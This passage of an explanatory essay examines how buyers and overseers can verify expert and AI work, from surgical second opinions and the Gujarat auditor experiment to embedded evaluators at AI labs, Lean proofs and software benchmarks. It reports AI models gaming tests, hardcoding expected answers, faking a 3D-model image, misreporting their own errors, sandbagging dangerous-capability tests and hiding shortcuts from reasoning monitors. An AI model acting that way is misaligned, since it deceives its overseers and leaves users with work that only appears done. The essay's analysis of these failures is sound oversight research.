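Separation also does not settle how to pay the person who diagnoses. In a laboratory experiment by Hennig-Schmidt and colleagues, which Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe, medical students chose how much treatment to give to imaginary patients. They tended to provide too much when paid a fee for each service and too little when paid a fixed sum per patient. An adviser who no longer profits from treatment may therefore start to do too little, unless somebody notices.

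### Compulsory second opinions for surgery

Separating the recommendation of surgery from its sale is expensive, so American insurers and unions tried adding second opinions. *Effects of Screening by Consultants on Recommended Elective Surgical Procedures* (McCarthy and Widmer, 1974) reported on programmes in New York in which another surgeon examined patients who had been advised to have an operation. The second surgeon did not confirm the need in 17.6% of cases where the programme required a second opinion, and in 30.4% where patients asked for one themselves. Patients who ask for a second opinion probably have more reason to doubt the first, so the lower figure is the better guide to ordinary recommendations.

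Neither figure measures how much surgery was unnecessary. Suppose that 90 of every 100 recommended operations are needed, and that the second surgeon rejects 10% of the necessary ones and 80% of the unnecessary ones. The surgeon will reject 17 operations, close to McCarthy and Widmer's figure, but 9 of those 17 patients needed the surgery. A programme that rejected 17 unnecessary operations and no necessary ones would have the same rejection rate.

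Supporters of the programmes also expected surgeons to become more careful once they knew that a colleague would review their advice. In Sah and Loewenstein's experiments, however, advisers with a conflict of interest became less careful when they knew a second opinion was available, so the programmes may not have had this effect. *The Cost and Value of Second Surgical Opinion Programs* (Lindsey and Newhouse, 1990) reviewed the research and found it too weak to establish whether the programmes saved money.

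### The auditors of Gujarat

An assessor can be a separate business and still depend on the party it assesses. The Indian state of Gujarat required certain industrial plants to hire an outside auditor to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high emissions risked losing the next contract.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested a different arrangement in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. The experiment ran for two years and covered 473 plants, about half of which they assigned at random to the new rules. These had several parts:

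- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid each auditor a fixed fee, set high enough to cover a proper inspection.
- Engineers returned to the plants and repeated a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeated ones.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but repeated measurements found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, as one would expect if they were making up numbers that would pass. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules at the same time were more truthful under the new ones, so the difference came from their incentives and not from their character or skill.

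The plants then cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the dirtiest plants cut it most. Honest audits led to these cuts because the regulator could fine or close a plant whose audit showed a violation.

The experiment changed selection, payment and checking together, so it cannot show which mattered most. The re-checks were probably important. If each reading has a 20% chance of being re-checked, an auditor who falsifies one reading has an 80% chance of going undetected, but one who falsifies ten has only an 11% chance. A modest number of re-checks can therefore deter habitual lying if the checkers are honest and the auditor loses something when caught.

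### METR at Anthropic

AI developers are in a similar position to the plants because they judge whether their own models are safe enough to sell, and outsiders usually have to take their word. Until recently, an outside assessor mostly worked from whatever the developer sent. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an earlier review of an Anthropic risk report, drew on a version of the report with five passages that the public did not see and on answers to more than two dozen questions.

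*An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". Six researchers have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*). Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. It cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

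The first large result concerned how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company from August 12 to October 29 and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They also studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though it used Anthropic's models free of charge.

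METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR would not have been surprised if the true rate had been 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

The private evidence also showed how a developer can tell the truth and still mislead readers. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up research substantially, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, in which the company's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the overall figure could plausibly exceed 2. From one of the private indicators, METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97, a figure that readers of the public report could not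 have distinguished from 1.3. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The difference mattered because Anthropic uses such figures to decide when stricter precautions apply. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low. But it also judged that the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, a finding that an assessor that only wanted to please the company would have left out.

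The public still had to trust METR for most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. For this assessment, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, a much broader right than the one it described in October. The work had begun in August, so older terms may have applied.

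METR listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. That helps, because readers can treat silence as a warning only if they know that evidence has been withheld. But the warning is weak when the developer has an innocent reason for silence. Anthropic, for example, would want to hide a successful research method from competitors whether or not the method made its models more dangerous.

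An assessment can be published without heavy redaction. Earlier in 2026, METR examined the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions. The speed of a company's research is probably a more valuable secret than most safety findings.

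### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access in September. The agreements that followed in November were narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, each with its own subject:

| Assessor | Subject |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice |
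| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, to help monitor and debug training |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. Transluce staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, with access to a handful of models, selected tests and many records of earlier runs. They will see the models' raw written reasoning. They can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it and must approve each team member. Transluce accepts no payment, while OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. Transluce says that this access is not comparable to an employee's.

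OpenAI will see the report before publication and may ask Transluce to remove non-public information. Transluce may disclose whether removals affected its conclusions, and will report which requests for access OpenAI refused. But it is not allowed to publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though it will have access to at least one. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees the company.

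In a larger assignment, six Apollo Research staff will work at OpenAI for four months and may publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Under further terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. The same terms prevent Apollo from publishing what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

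The rule on conversations protects OpenAI from rumours and mistaken recollections, but it also keeps an employee's warning from the public unless the company agrees or other evidence exists. Conversations are already limited. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that when an employee who is not on an approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

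OpenAI's published principles also include a period to fix problems before assessors' findings are published, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. The delay is sensible when the finding is a weakness that attackers could exploit. It does less good when the finding is that a company overstated how safe its model was, because users who relied on that statement need a prompt correction.

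METR's agreement gives it more freedom but covers less, only a single training run that OpenAI chose. According to OpenAI's announcement, as Mowshowitz quotes it, METR can set its own priorities and run its own experiments on that run, including searches for failures that OpenAI's monitors missed.

Goodfire's role is the least like an audit. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. This combines diagnosis with repair, as the cardiologists who performed angioplasty did, and it may have the same benefit, since somebody who has found the cause of a fault inside a model is well placed to help fix it. But the public should not count the result as an independent opinion, because Goodfire will partly be judging training runs that it helped to debug.

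### What the developers copied and what they left out

The new arrangements have some of the features that worked in Gujarat, but not the ones that took control away from the plant:

| | Gujarat, old rules | Gujarat, new rules | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the assessor | The plant | Chance | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Who pays the assessor's fee | The plant | A central fund | No fee | No fee |
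| Who repeats a sample of the work | Nobody, as a rule | Independent engineers | Nobody announced | Nobody announced |
| Who can act on a bad report | The regulator | The regulator | Anthropic | OpenAI and a board committee |

Refusing a fee removes the most obvious conflict of interest, and both METR and Transluce do better on this than the old Gujarat auditors. But those auditors feared losing the next contract, and an unpaid assessor whose influence and research depend on access can likewise fear that offending its host will lose it the next invitation. Transluce, for example, expects a broader assessment in early 2027, with terms still to be settled.

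Gyges (2026) takes this objection further in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to decline the audit, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic could withdraw METR's authority at any time. The article appeared before METR's November reports, which count against the idea that METR would approve whatever it saw, but not against the argument about authority. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners.

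AI developers have used their freedom to choose who tests their models. Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic declined to let the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. The company may have had good reasons, but plants in Gujarat could turn away one auditor and accept another only under the old rules.

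Re-checks would be harder to copy than random assignment. Chimney smoke is a credence attribute for people who live nearby, but an engineer with the right instrument can measure it in an afternoon and compare the number with the auditor's. A second team could likewise catch a false figure by repeating METR's calculations on the same data, but a biased judgement would be harder to catch. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate from test scores ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on the method of analysis. Two honest teams could therefore publish very different numbers, and a dishonest one could pick the number that suited its host without falsifying anything.

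The redactions are easier to check. A second reviewer with no stake in the developer or the assessor, and chosen by neither, could read the full report and judge whether each redaction protected a real secret or only the company's reputation. The reviewer could then publish a one-word verdict on each redaction without revealing what was removed. OpenAI's board committee will see Transluce's complete findings, but it belongs to the organisation under review, so it is not independent.

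## Tests, certificates and machine-checked proofs

The engineers in Gujarat could check an auditor's figures because they had instruments that measure smoke. A test like this can turn a credence attribute into a search attribute, or into an experience attribute if buyers see the result only after relying on the product.

Tests help partly because buyers can share the cost. Suppose that inspecting a restaurant kitchen costs $200 and that a diner would pay at most 10 cents to know how clean it is. No diner would hire an inspector. But if 10,000 people eat there between inspections, the cost is 2 cents each, and they can all read the result on a card in the window.

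Every test also leaves something out, and buyers can easily read more into a result than the test measured.

### Hygiene grades in restaurant windows

In 1998 Los Angeles County introduced cards displaying hygiene grades in restaurant windows. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores then rose by about 5%. A restaurant's revenue responded to its hygiene only after the cards were introduced, as one would expect if they had turned hygiene from a credence attribute into a search attribute.

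Jin and Leslie also found that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%, but Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, repeated the analysis with more data and could not confirm it. One of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had hit Southern California in the years before the grade cards. Illness then dropped sharply across the region in 1998, and Ho and colleagues found the same apparent effect in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. They point out that a few outbreaks cause most of the hospital admissions, so a comparison over a few years can easily produce a false positive. Better study designs avoid this problem but would miss even a fairly large effect.

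Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in a reply under the same title. They reported a pronounced decline in Los Angeles compared with central and northern California, but no significant decline compared with the rest of Southern California. The salmonella outbreak would have produced the same pattern even if the cards had no effect, so their effect on serious illness remains unknown.

The higher inspection scores are also ambiguous, because inspectors may become more lenient once a grade affects a restaurant's income. In *Fudging the Nudge*, an earlier study of more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions, Ho found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York.

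Jin and Leslie (2009), in *Reputational Incentives For Restaurant Hygiene*, found that the cards improved hygiene significantly, even though belonging to a chain or having many repeat customers already gave restaurants a reason to stay clean. Reputation is a weak deterrent because people with food poisoning often can't tell which meal caused it.

A letter grade is also easy to read, unlike the AI certificates that few buyers understand, but buyers still have to notice it. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that when Yelp posted San Francisco's hygiene scores, purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to the others. A prominent alert on the worst restaurants' pages reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that received an alert became less likely to receive another.

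A restaurant's hygiene grade covers what an inspector saw on one day, not the taste of the food, the origin of the ingredients or the state of the kitchen last night.

### DNA tests of fish

Few diners can tell one white fillet from another, but a laboratory can identify the species by comparing a short standard stretch of the fish's DNA, about 650 letters long, with a library of sequences from known species. In *Mislabelling of a depleted reef fish* (2004), Marko and colleagues used genetic tests to show that about three quarters of the fish sold in the United States as red snapper belonged to another species.

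Whether species is a search, experience or credence attribute depends on who orders the test and when. For an importer who tests a shipment before paying for it, species is a search attribute. For a diner who mails a piece of her dinner to a laboratory, it is an experience attribute, because she gets the result after the meal. It remains a credence attribute for everyone else in the restaurant unless she tells them the result.

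The test identifies the species but not where the boat caught the fish, whether its net was legal or how long the fillet has been frozen. It also covers only the fish that the laboratory sampled, so a restaurant can still serve something cheaper after one box passes. If the label is wrong, the test does not show whether the fisherman, the wholesaler or the restaurant changed it.

A tester can check hygiene, species and organic farming without knowing anything about the buyer, but no test of a new engine will show whether the car needed it. The same limit applies to AI work, because the strongest checks start from an exact description of what the user wants.

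### Multiplying the factors of an RSA number

The security of RSA, a widely used encryption method, depends on how hard it is to find the two prime factors of a very large number. Cryptographers test how hard this is on a published list of challenge numbers.

The factoring record had stood at 829 bits since 2020, but two people using AI coding agents broke it twice in September 2026, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). Eric Lu of Cognition factored an 862-bit number with the company's Devin agent, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic then factored an 896-bit number with Claude.

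Finding the factors took a lot of computing, but anybody can check them by multiplying. An 896-bit number has 270 decimal digits, and two factors of equal length have 135 digits each. Multiplying them by hand takes 18,225 single-digit multiplications and many additions, which a patient person could finish in a few days. A computer needs far less than a second. The checker doesn't have to trust Weis, Claude or the software, because wrong factors won't give the right product.

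Multiplying the factors is about as strong as a check can be, but it verifies only the factors. It does not show how much of the work the AI did, what the work cost, or whether Weis is right to warn that many organisations with large numbers of graphics chips could now break 1024-bit keys. That warning is an estimate, which readers have to judge from the details of the computation. Somebody could replace the estimate with a search attribute by factoring a 1024-bit number and publishing the result.

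### How Lean checks a proof

Most mathematical claims have no short answer that anyone can multiply out. The evidence for them is a proof, which may run to hundreds of pages and take experts months to read. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The process has four steps:

1. A person or a model writes the theorem in Lean's language, along with exact definitions of every term in it.
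2. A person or a model writes the proof, mostly as short commands such as "simplify this expression".
3. Lean expands the commands into a complete proof, in which every step applies one of a few fixed rules of logic.
4. A small program called the kernel goes through the complete proof and rejects it if any step breaks a rule.

Only the kernel has to be free of errors. If the model makes a mistake or a command has a bug, the kernel rejects the resulting faulty step. The kernel is several thousand lines long, short enough for specialists to examine closely, and programmers have written independent versions that can recheck the same proof. Lean can also list everything a proof assumes, including any placeholder the author used to skip a difficult step.

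The length of a proof then matters very little. Nobody could read 900,000 lines of AI-written code closely enough to rule out an error, but the proof assistant's kernel can check a proof of that length step by step. The proof's correctness is therefore a search attribute even for an evaluator who doesn't understand the proof.

### What the kernel leaves to people

The kernel confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement. People still have to decide whether that statement says what they meant and whether it matters.

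A formal statement can be true only because it applies to nothing. Lean will accept a proof that every even prime number above 2 is a perfect square, because there are no such primes. Lean's conventions can also change what a statement means. Its natural numbers don't include negative numbers, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and a statement that uses subtraction carelessly may not mean what it appears to mean. A model that writes its own statement and is rewarded whenever the kernel accepts the proof would benefit from mistakes like these. Someone other than the model therefore has to write the statement, or read it together with the definitions it uses.

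The difficulty of that reading varies greatly among the theorems that AI systems have proved:

| Theorem | What a reader of the formal statement has to judge |
|---|---|
| Fermat's last theorem | One line of arithmetic |
| Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture | Some standard terms, and the link to quantum computers |
| Navier–Stokes blowup | The equations, the meaning of "smooth", and the forces allowed |
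| Yang–Mills | What counts as a quantum field theory |

Fermat's last theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* (Linford, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 produced a machine-checkable proof of it in 30 hours. A schoolchild could confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem. But Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in the 1990s, so mathematicians already knew it was true.

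*Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reports that a research system running an unreleased Anthropic model proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture in November 2026. The conjecture dates from 2008, and the system, built by the startup Physical Superintelligence, took three days to prove it. The conjecture is roughly that if a simple enough formula always gives values between 0 and 1, and those values vary noticeably, then at least one of its inputs must have a sizeable effect on the result.

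Most people care about the theorem because it implies that, on most random inputs, a quantum computer cannot answer a yes-or-no question with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. This follows because the chance that a quantum computer answers "yes" is a formula of the kind the theorem covers. A reader who has only a certificate for the theorem must rely on earlier work for that link.

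Scott Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts have also gone through the proof and understood it. Their review added little certainty that the theorem is true, since the proof already had a Lean certificate. But experts who know why a theorem holds can judge whether the same idea would solve other problems, which they cannot learn from the kernel's approval.

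The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that they can "blow up", producing infinite speeds. Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. The theorem allows a smooth outside force to act on the fluid. That version is enough for the Millennium Prize problem, which carries a $1 million reward, but it leaves open whether a fluid can blow up without an outside force.

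In November the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that it can, which Terence Tao discusses in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026). Both results have computer-checkable proofs, but somebody has to read the two statements to see how they differ, and know some physics to see why the difference matters. Checking the proofs also doesn't establish who deserves the credit. Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge, and OpenAI denies having seen that work. Where an idea came from is still a credence attribute, because nearly everybody has to take it on trust.

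The Yang–Mills problem concerns the theory behind the forces inside atomic nuclei. It asks for a proof that a certain kind of quantum field theory exists and has a particular property. Specialists have proposed several definitions of such a theory, and a definition that is too loose might admit an object that no physicist cares about, so checking the formal statement takes expertise. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*, reports that physicists chosen by OpenAI affirmed the Lean version of the company's AI-made proof, while the 1,147-page written proof remained unreleased.

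OpenAI chose the physicists, much as each plant in Gujarat picked its own auditor under the old rules. This does less harm here because the physicists had to vouch only for what the proof proves, not for its correctness, and other specialists can repeat that judgement if they can read the formal statement and its definitions. The missing pages matter more to people who want to learn from the proof than to those who want to know whether it is correct.

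### Software tests and the people who merge the code

Programmers can also prove facts about software. The owner of the online shop could ask for a proof that nothing a customer types in the name field ever reaches the database as a command. Whether her program has the hidden weakness would then be a search attribute, at least for somebody who can read the statement that was proved. But somebody would have to find out what her shop needs before they could formally state that a simpler design would not have served her. Most programs come with tests instead of proofs because stating exactly what a program should do takes a lot of work.

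Each test tries a program on only one input. A program that takes just two 32-bit numbers has about 18 quintillion possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion per second would take 585 years. Tests therefore cover a tiny sample of possible inputs, and they don't measure qualities such as whether another programmer can understand the code.

METR has measured how much tests miss by asking whether a software project's maintainers would accept the AI's work. In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), it gave 18 real tasks from large open-source projects to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model's code passed the projects' tests 38% of the time, but none of the code that METR examined was good enough to merge as it stood. The usual problems were missing tests, poor documentation and untidy code.

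SWE-bench Verified is a popular benchmark that uses automatic tests to check solutions to real software problems. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed solutions by AI agents from 2024 and 2025. They would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that had passed the tests.

Maintainers are imperfect judges. When they reviewed human-written solutions that their projects had already accepted, they approved only about two thirds, and METR adjusted its figure of one half for this. Unlike human contributors, the agents also had no chance to revise their work after criticism. Newer models may do better on both measures, but their test scores alone cannot show whether the gap has closed.

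For the owner of a program, the readability of its code is largely an experience attribute. The problems with a tangled design appear months later, when somebody has to change it. A maintainer can judge the design in advance because he has dealt with such problems before.

### Automatic graders on freelance projects

Outside programming, tasks often have no written test, so developers are tempted to use a model as the grader. The Remote Labor Index is a set of 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human reviewers normally decide whether a reasonable client would accept each piece of work, but the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, tried using a model instead.

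新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, gives the human verdicts from July 2026. Reviewers accepted 16.1% of projects by Claude Fable 5, 8.3% by Opus 4.8 and 6.3% by GPT-5.5. The Center had adjusted its automatic graders to match human verdicts on older models. The graders ranked the new models in roughly the right order, but their scores were about two and a half times the human figure for Opus 4.8 and nearly three times for GPT-5.5, at almost 19%.

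The graders often failed for the same reason as the workers. To judge a 3D model properly, a grader has to open the file in the right software and move around the object, and AI agents still did this poorly. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted a faked picture of its 3D model, and only someone who opened the file could see that the picture did not match the object. A grader that looked only at the picture was judging a search attribute, and the object itself was effectively a credence attribute for that grader.

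This evidence also shows why a check that worked last year may fail this year. The Center based its graders on the mistakes older models made, and newer models made different ones.

### A near-tie on the index and 17 points by hand

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index of model capability. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with roughly equal scores. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) then compared them and four other models on tasks that Epoch's staff do. Astra averaged 65% and Fable 82%, a gap that the index had not shown.

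Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) had explained the grading a few weeks earlier in *We tried to automate Epoch*. The tasks include designing graphics, planning research and running small experiments. Staff grade each output by hand against a list of what they would expect from a human colleague, and a score of 100% means that Epoch could hand the task to the model.

A score of 65% is still a failure, because Epoch would reject or revise the work. Some items on the list are also much easier than others. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, allowed the models it was testing so little text that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. A grader who knew how to run such an experiment could recognise the mistake, but a reader who saw only the final report might have believed the finding.

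Epoch retired one task, making basic charts. Fable 5.1 could make an acceptable one in one try most of the time, so the staff partly automated that step. A chart is easy to judge at a glance, which probably made the task easier to hand over.

Benchmark scores and hand grades can disagree for several reasons. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three benchmarks of realistic office work, including the Remote Labor Index. They concluded that models with better scores should be more useful, but that a high score doesn't mean a model could do a whole job, because the tasks are too well defined and self-contained. A real employee has to find out what the task is and which information matters.

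A single score also averages over different strengths. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, breaks down Epoch's index for the previous pair of models:

| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole index | 166 | 164 |
| Software engineering | 164 | 167 |

Astra led partly because of its record score of 170 in mathematics. A buyer who wanted a model for programming and looked only at the total score would have chosen the wrong one.

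The ranking also depends on who chooses the tasks. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested the latest models on 206 tasks from 11 fields, such as chip design, law and biology. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first but found it weak at software engineering. Benchmarks can also be faulty. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch reviewed eight benchmarks in October. It verified one, judged three flawed and lacked the information to judge the other four.

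Epoch's own comparison is small. Its October round had 11 tasks, so two tasks that one model did well and the other failed almost completely would be enough to produce a 17-point gap. The finding that no model met the standard on any task is more reliable than the exact gap between two models, but it took expert staff to establish. Epoch can grade this way because it knows the work and has to do it anyway, and few buyers of AI work are in that position. Using another model as the grader would have worked poorly, since Epoch found that the models preferred their own output to better human work.

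### Why training on a test weakens it

A high test score is informative as long as doing good work is the usual way to get it, but training rewards any method that raises the score. Hong and colleagues compare this to a school that teaches its students to pass one particular exam.

Suppose a model gets a difficult programming task. An honest attempt succeeds half the time, and the tests accept it only when it is right. The model can also take a shortcut by writing a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. This always passes but is useless to the customer. At the start, the model does this in 2% of attempts. The shortcut earns 0.5 more reward on average, so under the simple account of training given earlier, each round multiplies the odds of the shortcut by *e* raised to 0.5.

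| Rounds of training | Outputs that pass the tests | Outputs that are right | Passes due to the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51% | 49% | 4% |
| 5 | 60% | 40% | 33% |
| 10 | 88% | 12% | 86% |

The developer sees the pass rate rise from 51% to 88%, while the share of outputs that are correct falls from 49% to 12%. The tests have not changed, but a pass has gone from good to poor evidence that an output is correct.

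In practice, training also improves honest attempts. If these always succeeded, shortcuts would have no advantage, so shortcuts are a greater danger on tasks the model cannot yet do properly. They also work only where a wrong answer can pass the check. Wrong RSA factors cannot pass, and there is almost no way for a wrong Lean proof to pass, provided that people set the statement to be proved and the model cannot change it or tamper with the kernel. Wen and colleagues used two easy tests per program, which left much more room for wrong programs to pass.

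Developers usually protect against this by keeping some tests out of training. In the example, the model would pass the hidden tests only 12% of the time after ten rounds, and the developer would notice the difference. But hidden tests also become less reliable with repeated use. A developer who trains 20 versions and releases the one that scores highest on the hidden tests is selecting partly for shortcuts that happen to work on those tests.

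Tests for dangerous abilities have a different weakness, because a low score can make the model easier to release. In its assessment of chemical, biological and nuclear risks, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) therefore also considers whether the model recognised tests and underperformed on purpose.

Developers can also look for shortcuts in the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Like the replaced car part, this reasoning can show what the expert did. For instance, a model may write that it can't solve the problem and will copy the expected answers instead, which the test results wouldn't show.

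*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google trained on this evidence by accident. A penalty meant for taking shortcuts also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

A monitor that read only the reasoning would have reported a great improvement. The model could avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer writing about them, and the reward treated both the same. The second could happen without the model deciding to hide anything, because reasoning that left out the shortcut went unpunished.

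Google gives the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The drawback of this policy is that a developer who reads a model's plan to take a shortcut cannot penalise the model for writing it. But the developer can still use the plan to find and fix the test that made the shortcut possible.

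## AI in use: outcome records, bills and liability

When a radiologist tells a woman that her mammogram is clear, the result will almost always seem correct over the next two years, even if the radiologist looked carelessly. In a recent Swedish trial, fewer than 2 women in 1,000 developed breast cancer between screenings. The quality of the reading is therefore a credence attribute for nearly every patient, but an experience attribute for a health service that follows 100,000 women and records who falls ill.

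### Breast screening in Sweden

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard or AI-supported screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In AI-supported screening, an AI system determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram and helped them spot cancers. The researchers counted interval cancers, meaning cancers diagnosed between screenings or within two years of the last one.

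| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers that screening detected | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The improvement in detection was statistically significant. Interval cancers fell by 12%, but this change was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. That range excludes a rise of 20% or more, which the trial was mainly meant to rule out.

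The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives group sizes of 53,043 and 52,872, so the rates correspond to about 82 and 93 interval cancers. The 12% difference is 11 women. A trial would need about 1.2 million women to have an 80% chance of confirming a true difference of 12%. Even the difference in cancers found at screening took a large sample to settle. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that after the first 80,033 women, the two groups' detection rates of 6.1 and 5.1 per 1,000 were not quite significantly different.

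Random assignment also shows what would have happened, on average, under the other kind of screening, which a single patient never learns. The published rates imply that doctors found about 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other, including interval cancers. Since the groups were alike at the start, the extra 65 or so are probably a mixture of cancers that would have appeared later and cancers that would never have caused trouble. Finding the first kind early may save a life, but treating the second is overtreatment. Detection improved for invasive cancers and not for those still confined to where they began, which is somewhat reassuring. But it would take much longer than two years to tell how many women were treated unnecessarily.

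### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. It estimates that human drivers there have an injury-causing crash about once every 265,000 miles. At that rate, a passenger who rides 5,000 miles a year would be in such a crash once every 53 years on average, so she can't judge from her own trips whether Waymo is safer than a human driver.

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Its published rates imply these totals:

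| Crashes involving | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 182 | 1,023 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |

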